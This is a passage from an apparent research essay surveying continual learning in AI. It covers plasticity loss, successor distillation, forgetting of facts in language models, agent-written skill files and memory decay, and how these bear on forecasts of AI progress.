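Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained a network to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, then trained the same network on another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. The later pairs were no harder on average than the early ones. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as badly as a much simpler network with no hidden layers.

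The researchers also compared keeping a network with replacing it. One network learned to recognise 5 classes of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, and kept training on the old classes. At each stage, they trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. At first the older network did better, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes its performance began to suffer, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

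Reinforcement learning can fail much more severely. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, then got steadily worse. After 20 million steps it was failing every attempt, even though the floor and the task hadn't changed. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active.

The best evidence so far on whether large language models have this problem comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). Millidge is the researcher whose "hive mind" proposal Patel passed on. The three researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, measured how quickly it learned,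 and discarded the copy.

At first, practice with other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later it made Vietnamese harder to learn. The smallest models got worse immediately after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train on about 77% more tokens before it starts to decline. With the unrounded exponent, a model with a billion weights would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to an earlier finding by other researchers that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

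For a model with 100 billion weights, the formula gives roughly 80 trillion tokens. This is a guess, since such a model would be over 300 times larger than any they tested. But if it is roughly right, loss of plasticity may not stop a large model from learning for a few more years. The researchers call the effect relatively small. They also found it in three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so it can occur without sudden changes in the training data.

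The cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. In one model, nearly 80% of the units in a single layer had become dormant, but in another that lost a lot of plasticity, dormancy didn't increase as learning got worse. Growing weights and attention that was too narrow or too diffuse didn't consistently match the decline either.

### Replacing the network to save the agent

If an old network is in bad condition but still performs well, a developer can train a new network to copy its behaviour and continue with the copy. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) did this repeatedly in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They had noticed that an agent's early experience is misleading. For instance, a beginner sees only the first rooms of a maze and badly misjudges how good each move is. They suspected that the features a network develops at this stage persist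 and make it perform worse in unfamiliar situations.

They tested the idea on image recognition by first training networks on flawed data, such as images with wrong labels, and gradually correcting it. The networks eventually got nearly all of the training images right, but they did much worse on new images than networks trained on good data from the start. Another 1,500 passes through the correct data didn't fix this. A new network trained only on an old network's answers for the training images recovered the lost accuracy.

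The new network surpassed the old one because it learned from the old network's answers on the training images, which were almost all correct by then. Copying the weights would have reproduced the old network exactly, including its bad features. Features that were somewhat useful did more lasting harm than nearly useless ones, presumably because the network kept building on them.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a fresh student learns from the current agent by distillation, then takes over and continues training, and the cycle repeats. This method improved results in a maze of rooms, a box-pushing puzzle and a set of video games with unseen levels. In one climbing game, scores rose on new levels but not on the training levels, as we would expect if the student had learned better features. The student learned from experience the teacher was already collecting, so the method needed no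 additional play, though training two networks takes more computing than training one.

Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, showed that the successor doesn't need its predecessor's answers. One network controls a simulated robot while a second trains on a record of everything that happens. At regular intervals the first network is wiped and the second takes control. Earlier methods that wiped the working network caused sudden drops in performance, because an untrained network had to act. With AltNet, each network has time to learn before it takes control.

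On average across four simulated movement tasks, AltNet scored about 38% higher than a single network trained for the same number of steps. It did nearly as well when its two networks were shrunk so that together they had no more weights than the single one, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Extra training doesn't seem to explain it either. In one comparison, AltNet scored 386 after 500,000 steps with four updates per step, or eight in total if each of its two networks made four. A single network scored 294 with eight updates per step and 162 with 32.

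An ageing network can also be renewed gradually. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each training step. In their tests, networks trained this way stayed able to learn indefinitely. Penalising large weights also worked well in several of their tests. A more recent method, from *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), moves little-used units only partway back to a fresh state, because resetting them completely can disturb the rest of the network. This method kept a walking robot from collapsing over 400 million steps on a floor with changing friction.

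So a learner can keep its ability to learn without being replaced. Most of these remedies add fresh randomness, through either a new network or new parts in an old one. Renewing only parts has the advantage that the network doesn't need to relearn the rest.

### Twenty facts in a row

A language model has much more knowledge to lose than a small robot or an image classifier. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time by updating the models' weights. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They then asked questions that the models hadn't trained on, including some that required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

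Some models were trained on a bare statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, while others were trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences. After 20 facts, the models trained on bare statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were about 3% and 37%.

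One might guess that varied examples store a fact more firmly. In fact they mainly protect the facts that came before. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught one fact, then ten others, and varied the teaching method independently for each part:

| How the model learned the first fact | Accuracy after ten bare-statement facts | Accuracy after ten varied-example facts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
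| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Repeating one sentence probably moves the weights further than training on varied text, which may be part of the reason. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for this.

The model retained traces of the facts it had lost. When a model taught with bare statements failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically still had 69% of the extra log-probability it had gained during teaching. Around 69% of the wrong answers contained material from facts the model had learned later, so it seems that questions that used to bring up the earlier facts now brought up later ones. This evidence is indirect because it rests on the probability of one sentence per fact, and nobody showed that the model could be made to use a lost fact again without a reminder.

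A successor trained on such a model's written answers would mostly learn wrong answers. A copy of the weights would keep the hidden facts, but also whatever was hiding them. A successor trained on examples of all 20 facts shuffled together might avoid the problem, because no fact would be the most recent.

General ability also declined. After the model was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its average score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Each fact reduced the remaining score by about 1.3% on average, a large loss for a sentence's worth of information. Keeping each update separate from earlier ones inside the network made no clear difference to how much the model retained.

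The paper's first version, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), tracked facts through up to 100 later updates and reported that none of the remedies tested kept the earlier facts reachable. It concluded that facts which must survive later learning are safer in the context window than in the weights. But the test was unusually hard, because most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, each was taught on its own, and the main experiments didn't retrain the model on old facts.

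### Updating one model without losing its skills

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with skills. As in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, one model is both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees extra guidance, in this case an expert's worked example. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems about using software tools alone and 100% with the example. Yet seeing the example changed the model's behaviour only about half as much as fine-tuning on the examples directly, and a smaller change makes forgetting less likely.

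One model was trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. With self-distillation, the model learned all three and kept them. Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its context window. Its advantage over fine-tuning grew from 4 points in a model with 7 billion weights to 7 points in one with 14 billion, but a model with 3 billion did better with fine-tuning. Self-distillation did not prevent all loss of older abilities, and the test covered a sequence of only three skills.

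O'Neill and colleagues had less success with similar methods on their 20 facts. Models that practised on their own answers ended at 27% to 31%, compared with 46% for fine-tuning on varied examples. The number of updates may explain why the two studies differ. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught new facts, about natural disasters in 2025, and reached 89% accuracy compared with 80% for fine-tuning, but they taught all the facts together. In O'Neill's main comparison, the teacher for each new fact was the model produced by all the earlier updates, so any damage could carry over into the next update.

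A model can also update its weights while it works. In Mao, Zhou and colleagues' *Learning While Acting* (2026), an agent attempts database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks in small batches. When it fails, a second model writes advice, and the agent tries again with the advice in its context. If a verifier confirms a new attempt succeeded, the agent trains on that attempt with the advice removed, so the weights have to learn what the advice supplied.

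This agent solved 59% of tasks on average. The best method that changed only the contents of the context window solved 49%, and the best of the other methods that trained the weights solved 52%. The advantage came from the database and operating-system tasks. On knowledge graphs, the agent scored 32%, below the 36% of a method with frozen weights. The score measures success on tasks as they arrive, so an agent could score well while forgetting its first tasks. The method also makes many extra attempts after each failure, which gives it more experience to learn from.

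### Generations that learn from a checker

Of the experiments in this group, Schröder's *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) is the closest to the scheme of successive models. It uses small Qwen3 models and two kinds of task that a computer can check. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of additional weights.

The first task is to predict what a program written in Lua will print. The current model writes programs, an interpreter runs them, and the programs whose output the model predicts wrongly become training examples. Each generation trains a new adapter from scratch on every example collected so far. Because the examples carry over but the adapter weights don't, the new adapter has no earlier training to forget.

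Schröder ran four separate lineages for four generations and tested them on programs from outside the training process. Average accuracy rose from 5.05% to 13.24%, without a larger model or a person supplying any answers. The gains shrank quickly:

| Generation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Processor time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.07 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 4.31 |
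| 4 | 0.28 | 11.90 |

Only the first two gains were statistically clear. The first generation took about 0.6 hours of processor time per percentage point gained, and the fourth took about 43. The training data doubled each time, so the slowdown wasn't for lack of examples. Schröder had no control group trained on the same number of randomly chosen programs, so it's unclear how much choosing mispredicted programs helped.

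The second task is editing files with commands in the text editor Vim. Here each later generation continued from the last accepted adapter and trained on old examples alongside new ones. A larger model wrote the exercises and supplied most of the solutions, so the first generation learned mainly from a stronger teacher. Under a fixed rule, each new version was released only if it clearly beat the last accepted version on new exercises and did not do noticeably worse on old ones.

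The first generation of the 8-billion-weight model passed 85 of 224 attempts at exercises it hadn't trained on, compared with 9 for the original model. The 4-billion-weight model went from 6 to 64. The larger model's second and third generations then met the rule for acceptance. The smaller model's second generation did not, so its third started again from the first, and it met the rule.

On a separate exam written by people, progress seemed to stop after the first generation, but the exam was too small to show whether it really had. The later versions of the larger model passed 30 and 32 of 400 attempts, the same as the versions they were meant to improve on. If exam results had kept improving in proportion to exercise results, the expected gain was 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and 100 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 2.8 points or more. Schröder calculates that at least 720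 tasks would be needed.

The rejection is weak evidence too. Schröder repeated the later training steps with different random choices, and the new version beat the old one on exercises in 16 of 17 runs. The release rule also counted several attempts at one task as separate tasks, which makes its decisions less reliable. Average scores on older exercises changed by between −2.7 and +6.7 points. There was no sign of severe forgetting, but small losses could have gone unnoticed.

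### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

It is easy to miscount experience when comparing replaced learners with persistent ones. If ten agents each learn for a week and the best one teaches the next generation, the lineage has used ten weeks of experience, including nine from agents whose results it discarded. For a fair comparison, the persistent learner should get the same ten weeks and the same chance to run several copies and keep the best.

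The comparison should count all the computing either side needs, including training the successor, running the teacher, checking the work, and training versions that the developer then rejects. Starting over takes more computing as data accumulates. Suppose each generation adds one unit of data, and each new model trains once on all the data so far. Ten generations would take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training. A model that trains only on the new data would take 10, or 25 with Shenfeld's self-distillation, which needs 2.5 times the computing. Starting over and self-distillation take the same amount at four generations, and after that starting over takes more. A persistent model with the same budget could use the difference to practise old skills.

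A fair comparison also requires that the new learner and the kept one have access to the same data. In AltNet, the new network can study a record of its predecessor's experience, and in the Lua experiment each new adapter sees every old example, but O'Neill's models had to learn each fact without going back to the others. Comparing those results would confuse the benefit of a new learner with the benefit of keeping old data. Both learners also need the same outside help, such as the large model that wrote solutions for Schröder's Vim agents.

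AltNet comes closest to this standard because it held the number of steps equal and, in one test, the number of weights too. The successors clearly outperformed the alternatives there, but those were mainly an untreated network and other methods that reset whole networks, not a persistent network maintained with partial resets. For language models, the retraining and self-distillation results come from different tasks, models and amounts of data, so they can't show which approach is better.

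## Can written notes and skill files carry what an agent has learned?

Every update to a model's weights risks damaging what the model already knew. An agent that writes notes for later agents avoids this risk, because only the stored text changes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes could replace learning in the weights for most practical purposes, without any theoretical breakthrough.

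The post describes two kinds of text. At the end of a task, the agent writes short memories, such as which language a company prefers, and these go into the context window of every later session. It also writes long documentation of what it did and learned, which stays on disk until a later agent looks it up. The post gives a first-hand account of software projects that already work roughly this way, with each new agent starting by reading a short file that points to much longer documents.

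### Fifty days of memories

Memories take up space in every session, so they eventually fill the space available. Suppose a model has a context window of 1 million tokens and needs 500,000 of them free for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it adds 10,000 tokens a day and fills the other 500,000 in 50 days. The post's author made these numbers up and considers them close to a worst case, since few people memorise 6,000 new words every day and keep them for life. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

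By the time the space is full, the developer may have released a new version, which inherits the memories and documentation and starts by compressing them. It may be able to write more densely, or delete material it already knows from training. The post suggests that this compression and a longer context window might provide another 50 days, and that every later version could do the same.

How well this works depends on what the compression loses. Suppose each version cuts the memories it inherits to half their length, then adds 500,000 tokens of its own. The total never exceeds 1 million tokens, so a window of 1.5 million would always be enough. But after a year, or seven handovers, the first version's memories would shrink to less than 1% of their original length. This does no harm if the text that was cut was padding or is still in the documentation. If useful information was lost, the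 ceiling from the earlier equation applies, with a fidelity of 50%.

### Training a model to write for its successor

Writing a good memory is hard because the model has to separate what it learned in the session from what was already in its weights, then guess how a new instance will react to the note. The post's author thinks this is why early chatbot memories were often irrelevant. Reading notes also takes skill. In the author's experience, the model Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up its notes even when they have nothing to do with the conversation.

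The post proposes training both abilities by reinforcement learning. Training normally scores a model on the task it has just done. Under this proposal, the model would write its notes, new instances would then use them on more tasks, and the reward would depend on how well all of them did, minus a small penalty for long notes. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would be quite different, and 1% would be identical. The different tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Scoring a long series of instances would also reward editing and deleting old notes.

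The author hadn't tried this approach and warns that the memories might become too dense for people to read. Still, it provides a way to verify notes, because a note counts as good only if later instances do better with it.

### Do skill files beat a long memory?

A skill file is a more structured kind of note that describes a procedure and when to use it. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve by writing their own. It used 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics), ordered roughly from easy to hard so that agents could reuse earlier skills on later ones. After each task, the agent saw feedback on its work and could create or revise skill files. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, these agents scored higher than agents that started afresh on every task.

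In three of the fields, Guan and colleagues then had two models keep their earlier work and feedback in the context window instead of using skill files. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was about 0.47 when the models started afresh and about 0.57 with either skill files or the earlier work in context.

The averages combine two types of task that gave different results. On tasks where only an exact answer counted, skill files did better than plain context in five of the six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. On open-ended tasks graded by another model, plain context did better in five of the six.

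Some of the learning may also have been shallow. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% correct to 86%, with or without skill files. It probably learned what form the answers should take, since it could hardly have learned that much medicine from 100 tasks. *Continual Learning Bench*, a test covering six fields, including disease forecasting and strategic games, also reports that agents often read too much into what they have just seen.

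A tie over 100 tasks is only a weak argument against skill files, because several years of work won't fit in a context window. Something has to select what to keep and shorten it. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, the researchers said that looking up records of past tasks had done worse than plain context in preliminary tests.

Skill files written by agents also have a lot of room to improve. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human-written ones on 20 tasks that an agent can't do reliably without instructions, such as filling in court forms. The agent passed 10% of the tests with no skill file and 75% with a human-written one. The best automatic method for writing skill files closed about 45% of that gap.

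Agents improved over several rounds when they could ask questions of a teacher who had seen the human-written file. Reviewing only their own work didn't help, and their files drifted. Good instructions also don't help if the agent ignores them. The agent used 88% of the human-written files, but only 49% to 58% of the files that one model wrote by three of the four methods. It used 83% of the files from the fourth method, but passed only 17% of the tests with them.

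Skill files can still help strong models with practical work. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports that finding relevant skill files and refining them raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

### When good advice does harm

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, studied how often skill files make performance worse. Six models each attempted half of the tasks in five fields. Five models turned the records of these attempts into skill files, and the original six then used the files on the other half of the tasks. Performance improved in 75% of the 150 combinations of file writer, file user and field, and got worse in 25%. In software engineering and spreadsheet work, 13% got worse, compared with 47% in simulated household chores.

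On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 scored highest without help, but the skill files it wrote were the least useful on average. The most useful came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model.

Good files were also hard to recognise by reading them. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skill files and asked which would help more. It chose correctly 46% of the time, and only 16% of the time when the true difference was at least 5 percentage points. In one pair, the worse file contained general advice about clarifying the task before writing code. The better one contained a warning that some programs don't calculate formulas, so the agent should work out the values and enter those instead.

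GPT-5.4 did much better, choosing correctly 74% of the time, when it looked for three features: an explanation of how the task goes wrong, specific instructions, and a list of risky actions to avoid. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers found the features by studying high-gap pairs from the same experiment. But asking models to include the features when writing skill files improved results in all nine settings tested, by 1.55 points on average. Asking for clarity, completeness and good structure made results slightly worse.

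This is a good reason to judge notes by their effects. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, built such a check into the writing process. Their system compares an agent's failures with similar successes, drafts a skill file, and has the agent do a set of tasks with and without it. The file's score is

net gain = (failures it fixes − successes it breaks) / number of tasks

If a file fixes 12 tasks out of 100 and breaks 5, the net gain is 7 points. The system revises the file several times and keeps the version with the highest net gain, or no file if the gain is too small. The latest version was often not the best one. By the eighth round, the latest version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1. The 8.1-point gain is somewhat inflated because the system chose the best version using the same tasks. On new tasks, accuracy rose in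 50 of 80 combinations of model and test, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5.

Ma and colleagues then gave skill files to models that hadn't produced them, which is closer to a handover between generations. Six models exchanged files for four types of task, making 120 transfers. 70% of the transfers did no harm, and 42% raised accuracy by more than 5 points. A file that had failed its original check counted as no change, which slightly inflates the 70%. About 36 transfers did harm, presumably with files that had passed the check with their original model. A developer would therefore need to retest inherited skill files with each successor.

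### Learning from weak predecessors

Good workers don't always write good instructions, so it matters whose experience goes into a skill file. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) compared files based on different models' work, using 382 workplace tasks from six jobs in technology companies. Files based on several models' work led to 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for files based on one model's work. Among the single models, the weaker ones provided better material for files that other models would use.

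Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts are useful for learning procedures. A strong model may avoid a mistake without mentioning it, so its record doesn't show that the mistake is possible. If a weak model makes the mistake, the skill file can include a warning. Using several models probably helps too, because it makes it easier to tell one model's habits from what the task requires. A million copies of Opus 9 would lack this advantage because they would all have the same habits.

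Huang and colleagues got a different result when they gave all six of their models two skill files for spreadsheets, one based on GPT-5.4's work and one on the work of Qwen3.5-9B, their weakest model. The GPT-5.4 file helped every model, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The Qwen file helped less and made some models worse, including GPT-5.4, which lost 2 points. With only one file of each kind, this doesn't refute the other result, but it shows that skill files based on a weaker model's work aren't always more useful.

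Another of their experiments may explain part of the disagreement. They varied the share of successful attempts in the records, and files based only on failures always did worst. But for household chores, files based on mostly failures and some successes did best, because the failures showed which actions were impossible and which made no progress.

An unreliable predecessor can therefore be a good source of notes, provided that it sometimes succeeds and there is a way to identify the successes. Notes have an advantage over training directly on the predecessor's work, because a skill file can describe a failed attempt as something to avoid, while a successor trained to imitate that attempt learns to repeat its mistakes.

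Varied experience doesn't guarantee good results either. Belikova and colleagues tested five methods of revising skill files, using either narrow or varied experience. On new tasks, the average gain was about 5 points with varied experience and roughly zero with narrow experience, but one method made the files worse in both cases. With narrow experience, that method had raised scores on its practice tasks by 14.9 points.

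### How notes go bad

Notes that were good at first can become less useful over time. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe four ways this happens to an agent whose weights never change:

- In compression ageing, the agent shortens its notes and drops a detail that a later task needs.
- In interference ageing, the right note still exists, but similar notes crowd it out. An agent that needs one client's budget may use another client's.
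- In revision ageing, a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version.
- In maintenance ageing, someone replaces the model or reorganises the memory, and facts disappear.

They tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions, and none was best in every respect. The table compares three of them. The archive keeps all conversations and searches them. With self-managed notes, the model decides what to write and change. The third system regularly merges its notes to keep them short.

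| Memory system | Model | Facts lost | Accuracy lost to interference | Changed facts answered with an old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 37 points | 57% |
| Archive | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| Self-managed notes | GPT-4o mini | 76% | 17 points | 50% |
| Self-managed notes | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 3 points | 4% |
| Merged notes | GPT-4o mini | 88% | 16 points | 19% |
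| Merged notes | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 23 points | 13% |

A better model helps only with the parts of the work that the model itself does. Haiku 5.5 kept its own notes almost perfectly, but it helped little with the archive, where the search often failed to return the right passage.

The fourth row shows that notes don't have to decay, at least on this scale. But the 50 sessions came to only about 122,000 tokens, which would easily fit in a modern context window, and a real job produces far more. The main tests also used direct questions about facts. Accuracy fell when the agent had to notice for itself that it needed a fact, for instance to draft an email to the user's gym, and most of the wrong replies still looked complete.

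The maintenance results matter most for a lineage, because every new version is a change of model. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model after 30 sessions and compared the outcome with a run that kept the original model. The archive lost nothing, and when GPT-6 Luna took over self-managed notes from GPT-4o mini, the share of facts that survived was 21 percentage points higher than without the change. But when Haiku 5.5 took over merged notes from the older Haiku 4.5, the share was 64 points lower. *Prosaic Continual Learning* relies on this step, in which a new version compresses what it inherits. Keeping the original records too would be safer, because a successor could then recover from a bad summary.

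Frequent rewriting can also damage skill files. *EVOGUARD* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had a small model rewrite a skill file after each simulated household task, then tested every version on separate tasks. Of 1,137 rewrites, 50% improved the file, 42% made it worse, and the rest made no difference. Even a model trained specifically to write skill files made them worse in 40% of its rewrites. A single task provides very little evidence, so an agent that searches one room without success may add a rule that makes sense only for that room.

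Revisions can also undo one another. In an example from *SKILLADAM* (2026), one revision of a travel-planning skill adds an instruction to choose the cheapest trip, and a later one adds attractions that break the budget. The paper proposes keeping a list of known problems and the solutions already tried. Its system also limits edits to small ones when the latest revision has helped in some cases and hurt in others.

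Testing every rewrite of a skill file properly would take much longer than the task that prompted it. Wang and colleagues instead trained a model to read the old and new versions and keep the better one. The model chose correctly for 86% of rewrites, up from 58% before training, and when agents used it as a filter, it rejected more than half of their rewrites. On household chores, agents succeeded 36.7% of the time without skill files, 45.5% when they accepted every rewrite and 56.5% with the filter. In simulated science experiments, accepting every rewrite was slightly worse than having no skill file, while the filter raised success from 10.2% to 15.3%.

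The filter can't help if none of the rewrites are good. In one set of chores that involved heating things, a larger model succeeded 51% of the time without a skill file, 16% when it accepted every rewrite, and 33% with the filter.

### Knowledge that can't go into a shared model

The plan to train Opus 10 on a million weeks of experience assumes that Anthropic can use all of it. Much of that experience would come from work inside companies, many of which wouldn't allow their internal records into the training data of a model that competitors also use. Many individuals would object too.

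Notes avoid this problem. A company can store them on its own computers and give them to Opus 10 just as it gave them to Opus 9. If it had trained a private copy of Opus 9 instead, it would probably have to repeat the training for each new version. *Prosaic Continual Learning* adds that a private copy might lose the savings from processing many customers' requests together on the same weights.

Private notes help only their owner. If a thousand companies need the same trick, each has to discover it separately, and the shared weights never improve. The loss depends on how much of what agents learn at one company would be useful at another.

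Some of what an agent learns in one job wouldn't be useful in another. Belikova and colleagues developed skill files for handling PDF documents in two different jobs. The project managers' file improved results on project managers' tasks by 11.7 points, and the data scientists' file improved results on data scientists' tasks by 6.2. When the researchers swapped the files, results fell by between 4.8 and 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries for executives, while data scientists wanted to extract data. If two jobs in the same industry differ this much, many of one company's habits probably don't belong in a shared model.

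General lessons are the greater loss, but they may also be easier to share. For example, a company could share a reminder to check whether totals include tax without revealing the confidential fact that a named client's totals already do. It could remove the private details and release the rest, or train a private copy on its most sensitive work and let the shared model learn from everything else. Removing private details is never completely reliable, so some companies would still refuse to share.

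People who don't need secrecy can publish their notes and documentation, as one commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends, so that developers' training data will include them. Later models can then use the material without needing it in the context window. The latest model still lacked the commenter's newest work, because its training data ended almost a year earlier.

### What is hard to write down

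Skill files work best for tasks with clear, fixed steps. Zhong and colleagues found that the files helped less with open-ended tasks and sometimes made results worse. Similarly, in *ContinualSkillBench*, plain context usually did better on open-ended answers. A full record of past work contains examples of good judgement that the agent may be unable to turn into rules.

Skill files also help less with tasks that require a lot of background knowledge. In chemistry, Ma and colleagues' skill files improved predictions of how much product a reaction would yield by 16.1 points on average across six models, but helped only a few models predict the properties of molecules. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the second task depending more on knowing facts than on following a procedure. An agent could in principle write the facts down, but they might fill a textbook.

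Other skill files fail because the model reading them can't use them well. Some led Qwen3.5-9B to try sophisticated spreadsheet methods that it couldn't carry out reliably, and it did worse than with its own simpler approach. GPT-5.4 benefited from the same kind of advice. Even excellent notes may be useless to a reader that lacks the basic concepts altogether, as in Byrnes's linear algebra thought experiment.

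A successor with different weights might be able to use notes that its predecessor couldn't. If a skill file has proved useful and isn't private, a developer could also distill it into the successor's weights, using a teacher model that can see the file, and remove the file once the successor performs just as well without it.

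## How does the answer change forecasts of AI progress?

In 2025 Patel and two Anthropic researchers, Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, disagreed about what would happen if AI progress stopped. Bricken and Douglas thought companies would still automate white-collar work within five years, because the work is valuable and data on each task is easy to collect. Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He thought models would do many parts of a job fairly well but couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful.

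Bricken and Douglas were relying on succession, since the data they had in mind would train later models. If Patel is right that an employee has to learn on the job, collecting more of this data helps much less.

If persistence is necessary, forecasting AI progress mostly means guessing when someone will invent it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected the yearly chance of a breakthrough to fall after 2030. The computing used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that rate can't continue beyond this decade. So if no one has invented persistence by about 2030, it could take much longer.

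When succession is enough, the forecast becomes a rate:

gain per year = generations per year × (new skill per generation − skill lost in each handover)

How much skill each generation adds depends on how much useful experience it gathers, and how much is lost depends on how accurately skills are passed on. Generation length can also matter a great deal. In the earlier example, 50 generations that each add one concept would take 12.5 years with a new version every three months, but less than a year with a new version every week.

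### How long is a generation?

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI has kept up a similar pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists its test results by date in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It added GPT-5 in August 2025, then versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, which makes four successors in eight months. METR may test a model well after its release, so these dates give only a rough average of the time between releases.

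At one version every three months, a lineage would have about 24 more generations by the end of 2032. But some of those could be the same base model trained further.

Patel (2026) discussed this with Millidge, John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab and Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. 张 summarises the conversation in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). Millidge said that developers still train new base models because an existing one eventually stops improving with further training. All three expected the time between releases to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point continual learning would really be solved.

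Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, already works on a scale of hours. According to O'Neill, it tests its Composer model on an internal benchmark every five hours, releasing the latest version if it has improved and discarding it if not.

Faster replacement also means more handovers. The distillation experiments described earlier suggested a fidelity of about 98%. If every handover loses the remaining 2%, the losses add up quickly:

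| Time between versions | Handovers a year | Old skill left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 92% |
| 1 week | 52 | 35% |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.06% |

A lineage with daily versions would need a fidelity of about 99.98% to lose as little in a year as one with quarterly versions. Smaller updates should each do less damage, but O'Neill said that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of updates, whether developers use fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves old abilities better but adds little new knowledge. A forecaster who expects succession to get much faster is therefore also assuming progress in reducing forgetting, the main obstacle to persistence.

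### How the forecasts have held up

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast about learning on the job | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning by 2032 | Not yet due |
| A co-author of *AI 2027* | 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei | August 2025 | Some evidence that it's easier than it seems | No date to check |
| Sholto Douglas | By January 2026 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Looks wrong |

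*AI 2027* describes a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress in which developers first add a weekly fine-tuning run, using more and more data from real work, and then a daily one. A more elegant method replaces these runs in mid-2027. In a comment on Patel's essay, one of the scenario's authors argued that AI systems would speed up research on algorithms once they programmed better than any human. A method that seems likely to arrive in 2032 at today's pace might then arrive years earlier.

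Douglas's prediction, as Transformer reported it, has less than a month left. In September, O'Neill still described forgetting as an unsolved problem. By October, Sutton and Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but he hasn't yet demonstrated a cure in large models, so this doesn't satisfy the prediction. Douglas could defend the prediction only by counting better notes and frequent retraining as a satisfying solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had expected something like this. He thought scaling up existing systems alone would produce behaviour indistinguishable from human learning.

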